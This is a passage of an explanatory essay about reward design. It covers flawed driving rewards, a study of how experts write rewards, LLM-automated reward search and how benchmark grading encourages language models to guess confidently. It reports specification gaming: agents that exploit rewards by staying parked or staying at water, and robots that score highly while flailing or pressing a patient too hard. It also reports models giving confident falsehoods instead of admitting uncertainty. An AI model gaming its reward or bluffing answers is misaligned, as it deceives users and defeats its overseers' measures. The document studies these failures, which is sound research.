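The warning against rewarding an agent for its methods was easy to find, since it appears in both *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. But Sutton and Barto spend only four paragraphs on designing a reward when nobody has supplied a measure of success, so students get little guidance on what to do instead.

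Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum of several terms and adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why they found no trained car exploiting a blatant loophole, like the one that kept the bicycle circling. Designers checking the results of each change would have noticed a circling car and changed the reward.

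Tuning by eye is less useful against faults that appear only in other conditions. The final weights may suit the particular algorithm and training length the designer used, a risk researchers have since studied in controlled experiments. If the designer then compares several algorithms on the tuned reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for hints kept separate from the main reward, or when watching the car teaches the designer something new about good driving.

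There is little evidence that any team knew of the specific flaw in its own reward. Jaritz and colleagues clearly knew that theirs held the car in the middle of the track, but the review contains no sign that any team knew its reward ranked a crash above a parked car. Probably nobody checked, since the calculation takes a few minutes and a team that had done it could have tried a larger penalty.

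Of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards, only three reported the total reward their cars earned. Most compared cars by other measures, so a strange total would not have appeared in the results. Using other measures has the merit of not treating the reward as a measure of good driving, but leaving out the total makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because the reward was wrong or because the car had not learned to maximise it.

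### Why a designer might want a low penalty

A heavy crash penalty can teach a car never to move. Suppose the reward is again 1 point per kilometre and a car that is still learning crashes every 4 km. With a penalty of 3 points per crash, it gains a net 1 point every 4 km and keeps practising. With a penalty of 20, it loses 16 points over the same distance, and the quickest way to improve its score is to stay parked. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this problem in a reward that penalises collisions but gives nothing for progress, so the best strategy is often to stay still. It also describes a reward whose large safety penalties lead to comfortable but overly conservative driving.

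Knox and colleagues reply that a low penalty should be temporary. The designer can raise it to its proper value as the car improves, or start with a car that already drives fairly well. Their argument is stronger, because a penalty that suits a car that is just starting to learn is too small for one that crashes once in 1,000 km. But they did not show that training with a realistic penalty works, and they list this as future work.

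The papers also described research prototypes, most of which drove only in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues say they do not mean to condemn any of the work, and that the racing game should not be judged by real-world safety standards. A researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm learns faster than an old one may reasonably put little effort into the reward. The flaw would become serious if somebody later used the same reward to train a car for real roads.

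Writing a complete reward would have been much harder than raising the collision penalty. Even progress is difficult to score. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most commuters would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre were worth $1 to the people involved and deaths were the only cost, driving would break even with parking at one death per 11.6 million km. Driving would have to be safer than that to be worthwhile, and a car that could drive more safely still would score higher by doing so.

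### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use many of the same components. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages terms for speed, lane centring and gentle steering, and replaces the average with −10 after an accident. If good driving earns half a point per step, the car makes up for that penalty in 20 steps. The paper counts stopping dangerously as an accident, so a car that halts in traffic can receive the same penalty as one that crashes.

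The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives points for progress along the lane and for speed, subtracts points for distance from the lane centre, and adds a bonus for finishing or a fixed penalty for crashing. The progress and speed terms largely reward the same thing. A car at 40 km/h gets half as many speed points per step as a car at 80 km/h but takes twice as many steps to cover the same road, so both get the same total before discounting. The crash penalty is fixed while the other points grow with distance, so on a long enough trip, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, however large the penalty is.

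These examples show that the older style is still in use, but not how common it is. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the field's persistent challenges. It also lists lane deviation among the most common measures for evaluating trained cars, alongside success and collision rates. A car that leaves the lane centre for a good reason may therefore lose points in evaluation as well as in training.

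In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises designers to write a reward for outcomes first, add any hints as a separate function, and plot the total reward with and without hints during training. If the total with hints rises while the total without them falls, the car is learning to collect hints rather than to drive well. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) makes a similar separation. In it, a language model writes a shaped reward as code, because the true reward is sparse and usually impossible to observe directly. The paper's definition of the problem also includes a separate function that scores each whole drive.

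Other researchers look inside the trained system for signs of a poor reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving systems that share an architecture and training data but learned from three different rewards. On 50 recorded real-world scenarios, the reward's content affected which parts of the scene the systems attended to. An engineer could measure attention to check, for example, whether a car has learned to attend to pedestrians, though a car that does so can still drive badly.

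Researchers now use both rewards that people write by hand and rewards that AI models write or supply. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests its method against 11 others whose rewards come from human experts, language models or models that interpret images. One of the expert rewards is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a reward like that can teach a car to stay parked.

Peter Stone, who co-wrote the 2023 study, also worked on a system that automates the search for a reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose reward functions for a racing game from written instructions. A second model, which can interpret images, compared the resulting driving, and people gave feedback. The search produced cars competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing system. The search is still trial and error, but the designers state what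 they want in words before it begins, so they can judge the driving against something other than the reward.

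## Tests of how experts and language models write reward functions

Published driving rewards don't show how their designers arrived at them. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error, which is how the driving teams had tuned theirs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied these consequences by watching 30 people write rewards for the same small task. They also surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

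### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to maximize the number of steps without hunger. A good agent goes back and forth between the water and the food.

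Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, the points per step in each of four conditions. One participant, P23 in the study's records, chose these:

| Condition | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

Under this reward function, an agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step is never thirsty, so over 200 steps it collects 200 × 0.5 = 100 points without eating anything. The function looks sensible because the agent earns about half a point for each need it meets.

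Whether going back and forth scores more than 100 depends on the distance. The table gives approximate averages for 200 steps at the shortest and longest distances on a 4 × 4 grid, ignoring discounting. The averages are for an agent that turns back if it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, and otherwise eats until thirst returns, which takes 10 steps on average.

| Behaviour | Steps without hunger | Steps without thirst | Total under P23's reward |
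|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Alternate, 3 steps apart | 106 | 146 | 124 |
| Alternate, 9 steps apart | 45 | 117 | 77 |

When the food is 3 steps away, alternating between food and water scores higher than staying at the water. At 9 steps, the agent that alternates spends most of its time walking, often thirsty, so staying at the water scores higher even though the agent never eats. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the best policy for this reward. The policy was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners the agent stayed hungry and not thirsty.

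The bonus for not being thirsty is responsible. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step without hunger and x points for each step without thirst. At a distance of 9, staying at the water scores higher if

200x > 45 + 117x,

which means any x above about 0.54. At a distance of 3, x would have to be nearly 2. P23 rewarded the two needs equally, so x was about 1, which is safe at the short distance and harmful at the long one. The potential formula would have avoided the problem by taking the bonus back whenever thirst returned.

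### What the experts got wrong

The participants came from four American research universities and included seventeen PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

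Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. This is a strict standard, since 25 of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each new agent, and participants tried only about four rewards each, so some probably never saw their final reward in a layout where it failed. The test also used each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from a discount factor that made distant food nearly worthless rather than from the four numbers in the reward.

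Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and concluded that the main cause was a habit of judging each condition separately, which about 83% of participants did. P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. This is a defensible ranking of single moments, but the algorithm adds up the points over the whole episode. An agent that never leaves the water gets 0.3 points at every step, for a total of 60, while one that alternates between food and water at a distance of 9 would score about −17. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

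These mistakes look much more like ignorance than a deliberate trade-off. The participants knew exactly what the target was, had a small financial incentive to do well, and gained nothing from a flawed reward. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger matches the target exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added something else. They may have hoped to speed up learning, which is a reasonable aim in a one-hour session, but most seem not to have noticed the possible downsides.

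Understanding reinforcement learning in general did not prevent the mistake. Anyone who has passed a course in it has learned that the agent maximises total reward. P23 even described the problem aloud, saying that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23's own reward function gave half a point for that condition. It is unclear whether P23 made the remark before or after writing the function, but either way, a designer can understand how a certain kind of reward function fails without working out whether a particular one will. The driving teams whose reward functions ranked a crash above a parked car may have been in the same position.

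The comparison with professional teams has limits. A company can spend months on a reward and have colleagues check it, but its task is usually far harder than the participants' and it rarely has an exact measure of success. Participants caught some faults through trial and error, since about half pointed out an error at least once before changing their reward.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

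A reward function can be badly tuned even when its best policy is the right one, because an algorithm may not find that policy in the time available. Booth and colleagues call tuning a reward function to one algorithm "reward overfitting", by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and poorly elsewhere.

Write A(r) for the average true performance of agents trained on reward r with the algorithm and settings that the designer tried, and B(r) for the average over a wider range of algorithms and settings. The reward r is overfit if there is another reward r′ such that

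A(r) > A(r′) and B(r) < B(r′).

Suppose agents trained on r go 50 steps without hunger under the designer's algorithm but only 5 under another, while agents trained on r′ go 45 steps under both. The designer will choose r, although r′ is much better on average across the two algorithms.

To see how common this could be, the researchers generated rewards for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four conditions one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped some that plainly could not work, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (how far each experience changes the agent's estimates). Then they ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training.

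The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlations between settings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Random variation between training runs probably lowers these correlations somewhat, because many of the rewards must have been close in quality. One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs with a discount factor of 0.8, its agents averaged between 43 and 51 steps without hunger per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was between 2 and 10.

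Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The researchers tested four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, and the correlations between the algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode under one algorithm and almost none under another. The researchers had picked this reward as an extreme case, and in 30 new runs the gap narrowed to about 28 steps against 3. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards simply gave 1 point for each step without hunger.

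The paper also reports that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, but this figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It means 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. The researchers counted a reward as overfit if another that the same person had tried did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not test rewards with the participant's own algorithm, so they did not check the first half of the definition. The test is also easy to fail. If someone tries four rewards and the three algorithms rank them independently, a reward picked at random will be the best under all three only one time in 64.

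Overfitting does little harm to a designer who will use only one algorithm, but it can mislead researchers who test changes to an algorithm. If performance drops when they remove a component, the component may have been useful, or they may have tuned the reward to work with it. Like Knox in his lecture slides, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one that helps an algorithm learn.

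### Language models in the designer's place

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing methods that do so. Most of these methods follow the same loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
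2. Software checks that the programs run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. The method scores the trained policies, either with the benchmark's own measure or by showing frames of the behaviour to a model that can interpret images.
5. The method keeps the best candidate and gives the language model feedback for the next round.

In the comparison, most methods ran five rounds of eight candidate rewards, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Training on all the candidates takes a lot of compute, but it is useful because their quality is hard to judge before training. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the best of the eight rewards led to success in 89% of attempts, and the worst led to no successes.

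Researchers have proposed many refinements to this loop. The BIRD team switched 30 of them on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its own history;
- summarising the feedback;
- scoring candidates by whether the policy completed the task;
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training.

With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level, about one useless refinement would look helpful by chance, so most of the four that looked helpful probably do help. The other 26 may still help a little, since many of the results were inconclusive. Several of the refinements were the team's own ideas, so people's intuitions about how to automate reward design seem unreliable too.

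The search improved policies without bringing the rewards closer to the hand-written reference rewards supplied with the benchmarks. The team measured the distance between the two for 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. This isn't necessarily a fault, because very different rewards can teach the same behaviour. But it is also what one would expect if the search were fitting rewards to a particular learning algorithm.

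### High scores for flailing and for excessive force

The more serious problem is that the reference reward, which decides which candidate wins, can be high even when the robot moves unnaturally. Two of the tasks require a simulated humanoid robot to walk or crawl, and their reference rewards combine posture, forward speed and low effort. Human raters watched 67 trained policies. Of these, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs.

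The flailing has other possible causes besides the language model. The researchers wrote simple scripts that earned comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, so the hand-written reference reward can give high scores to behaviour that few people would call walking. The language model was not given that reward, but several of the methods used it to choose among the candidates. The task descriptions also tended to leave out how the robot should move, and an engineer who only wanted it to get to the other side might accept the flailing.

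The same excuse does not apply to a test in which a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. In simulation, one policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. The paper cites a safety standard for robots that work near people as evidence that this would cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but those terms may have been weighted badly. The simulator also comes with a reward based on human preferences, which was a better measure because the policy scored poorly on it, but the search did not use it.

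Only two people rated the clips, and both had co-written the paper. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Of the 75 clips they rated highly for completion across all the tasks, they rated only 11 as clearly unnatural. For the humanoids, nearly every naturalness rating was at the bottom of the scale, including those for low-scoring policies. The methods had not produced a natural gait, and there is no sign that the high-scoring policies moved less naturally than the rest.

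Force is hard to see on video, so watching the robot more carefully would not have solved the problem with the arm. The raters' judgements of completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the tasks with patients. An automatic judge that sees only images has the same difficulty. When Claude Opus 5 judged the clips, it was about as accurate as the human raters on poor and middling policies but much less accurate on the best ones. A method that relies on such a judge may therefore stop getting reliable feedback once its policies become good.

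### Checking a reward against people's preferences

Knox and colleagues tested driving rewards by asking whether a crash scored higher than a parked car. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several examples of behaviour (trajectories), and a program calculates how the reward ranks the same examples. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in the opposite order and there are no ties, the coefficient is

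(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The paper's example is a driving reward that gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The reward agrees with them on the other five of the six possible pairs of these four outcomes, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

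Calculating the coefficient requires no training, and safe shaping does not change it as long as the trajectories start from the same situations. But it can reveal a fault only if the ranked examples include one that the reward gets wrong. Examples from a grid with food and water 3 steps apart would not expose P23's reward, since alternating scores higher there. The BIRD team tried a much cruder check, testing only whether a reward scored an expert's behaviour above random behaviour. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they dropped it.

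Two small user studies suggest that the coefficient helps. In the first, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the better one 65% of the time without the coefficient and at least 93% of the time with it. The test favoured the coefficient because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the true measure of success. A real expert would make mistakes and would have to spend time on the ranking.

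The second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Eleven practitioners chose eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landings on video, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the total reward for each landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

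The difference is barely statistically significant, and it depends on very few people. In the group of five that averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 points, one person must have written a reward that worked almost perfectly and the other four must have written rewards that hardly worked at all. One more success in that group would have doubled its average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly, and used them to teach different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

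### Treating a written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an older proposal, accepts that designers will make mistakes and changes how the system interprets the reward. The system treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those situations, and from this it can work backwards to a range of things the designer may have meant.

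In one example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training area has no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would produce the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. When the robot later meets lava, it should consider that the designer might have intended either reward. If crossing the lava would gain 5 points under one and lose 95 under the other, a cautious robot goes around. In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way avoided the lava, while robots that took the reward literally drove through it. However, a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also avoid harmless things.

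P23's reward fits this account well. It produced the right behaviour when food and water were close together. A system that treated the reward as evidence from those layouts would have reason to doubt it when food and water were far apart. For this reason, Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design.

Later work tries to get more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then infers a common one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which the current reward may fail and shows them to the designer. In one case, it found that a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which a simple difficulty rule would have skipped as easy. The method produced better rewards than the designer's original,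 but the experiment used simulated designers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a step-by-step process for people without expertise, who list their objectives and then set the weights by answering questions about which outcomes they prefer.

There is little sign that these tools have replaced trial and error. Nearly everyone in Booth and colleagues' survey, published more than five years after inverse reward design, still worked that way. CARD, one of the methods in BIRD, screens rewards in a similar way to the coefficient. It rejects, before training, any reward that ranks recorded failures above recorded successes. Most of the other methods choose among rewards by training on them and comparing benchmark scores, which cannot expose a fault in the benchmark.

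## Right-or-wrong grading and confident guessing by language models

Most leading benchmarks for language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Users want right answers too, but when a model doesn't know the answer, most would rather it said so than gave a wrong one. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but these benchmarks score the last two equally.

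Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, argues that models keep guessing like this partly because benchmarks reward it.

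### Why a guess never loses

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. For example, a model that picks a random date when asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess earns on average

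p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a 100-question test. Both answer the same 60 questions and get 54 right. The cautious model abstains on the other 40, while the guessing model answers them all and gets 8 right.

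| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Guessing | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model scores 8 points higher than the cautious model, although it makes more than six times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point, the cautious model scores higher, because only one in five of the guessing model's extra guesses is right.

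The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors, but it also got slightly fewer questions right, so its accuracy was slightly lower.

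### What leading benchmarks credit

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests out of 10. The model is instructed to give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way. An honest "I don't know" may well fall into the lower group, so even this benchmark may encourage guessing.

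These ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence, so they cannot show how benchmarks in general treat abstention, but developers report results on many of them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where picking one of four options at random earns an average of a quarter of a point per question.

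Some tests give credit for declining to guess. One question in a social bias benchmark describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the evaluation project HELM includes this benchmark on its safety leaderboard, not on the leaderboard it features first.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Grading does not explain why models produce falsehoods in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace these to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. The test for sorting contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and the model labels a statement valid if it assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that, approximately,

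share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly.

If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong. The exact bound is 20% minus two terms. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones, as a question about someone's birthday does. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

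Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For such facts, the expected error rate is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the data.

This part of the argument is well supported. It is a theorem that holds even if the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues say later experiments largely agree with it. But it doesn't cover every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear many times in training data because their writers publicise them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores information less reliably than a database.

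The theorem also applies only to calibrated models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that hallucination is inevitable for every model, but it defines a hallucination as any output that differs from the true answer, which would include "I don't know".

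### Whether grading keeps the errors in place

Developers could teach models to abstain during the training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues claim that benchmarks discourage abstaining, and they tested this incentive on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.

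| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other models', but it lowered accuracy in all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the check improved every model's score.

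The experiment demonstrates the incentive but not its effect on developers. It doesn't show a company rejecting such a check because of a benchmark, and a company could also reject one because it requires two answers and a judgement for every question. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. OpenAI can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, however public leaderboards score them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes training a model on a benchmark's score from using the score to choose among finished models, and the incentive is more direct in the first case.

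Other parts of training may matter as much. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four families of open models through successive stages of training. When developers trained the models on preferences between answers, their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed. Preference training does not mark answers right or wrong the way a benchmark does, so raters who prefer agreeable answers could add to overconfidence even if the grading rule changed on every benchmark.

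In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of confident guessing inside ten open models. The models' internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small program trained on the activity of these components improved the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 points.

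These models evidently had some of the information they needed to abstain but didn't use it. Training that rewards guesses might cause this, but so might preference training. To find out how much grading contributes, researchers would have to train the same model with grading that rewards guesses and with grading that doesn't, then compare the errors.

### Why the rule persists

Right-or-wrong grading is simple and objective, and it produces one number that anyone can use to compare models. Penalizing wrong answers requires people to agree on how bad an error is, which depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

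Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions is an established alternative to right-or-wrong grading, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for why developers don't use it. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for when a classifier should decline to answer in 1970. Several large exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. OpenAI's own researchers have now published work describing how right-or-wrong grading rewards confident guessing.

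A laboratory that reported only a score that penalises wrong answers would have a lower number to compare with its rivals' accuracy. Any shared metric benefits from this kind of lock-in, but it explains less here than it did with BLEU. A single run of SimpleQA counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because its standard grading instructions include a "not attempted" category. A developer could therefore publish accuracy and the error rate together without further testing. Multiple-choice exams would need a small change, since many offer no "I don't know" option.

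Researchers have built separate tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that these are enough, and cite a 2025 Stanford report that such benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Even a popular hallucination test may not change how models rank overall. Suppose an index averages ten tests, nine with right-or-wrong grading and one for hallucination. If guessing raises each of the nine scores by 3 points and lowers the hallucination score by 20, it still raises the average by 0.7 points.

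A separate hallucination test is also not enough on its own. *PhantomBench* (2026) counts every reply except an abstention as a hallucination, so a program that always abstained would get a perfect score.

### Arbitrary penalties, empty confidence and useful guesses

The choice of penalty is partly arbitrary, and it can change which model scores highest. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model that adapts to the stated rule can then do well at every penalty, including zero. They also note that current grading already sets a penalty of zero, which is arguably a worse choice than deducting 1 point.

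A stiff penalty for wrong answers also creates a problem. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have ranked first with a score of zero. The models deserved low scores for their overconfidence, but the result means that a leaderboard should use several penalties or also show accuracy.

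Benchmarks could ask for a stated confidence instead, and Humanity's Last Exam already reports how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. A model can do well on this measure without its confidence being useful. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time matches perfectly if it gives 20% confidence for every answer, but this does not show which answers are right. Moon found a real case when training OLMo 3 to state better-calibrated confidence. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. This was closer to the truth than the original model's near-certainty, but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

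Users may also want a guess. Someone trying to remember a film title loses little from a wrong suggestion, and a programmer with good tests can discard a faulty fix. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than ones that state a penalty for wrong answers. Their three categories also omit hedged replies such as "I would guess", which may often be the most helpful.

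### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric works only if models respond to it, and the four leading models did to some extent. When the question stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22, without retraining. All four models abstained more as the penalty increased.

Moon's results for smaller models are much less encouraging. The main tests covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

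A high abstention rate can therefore be a misleading proxy for following the rule. With the added line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so the rate had little room to rise. But that does not explain why the rate fell without the line.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered only 1% of questions. With an added instruction to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%.

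Applying the threshold outside the model may be more reliable. In Moon's version, a program gives the model's answer only if the answer's estimated chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The program answered fewer questions at higher thresholds, as it should (46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9). But calibrating the estimate requires questions with known answers. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used the program on a set from another source, the program did worse at 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

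### What developers have reported since

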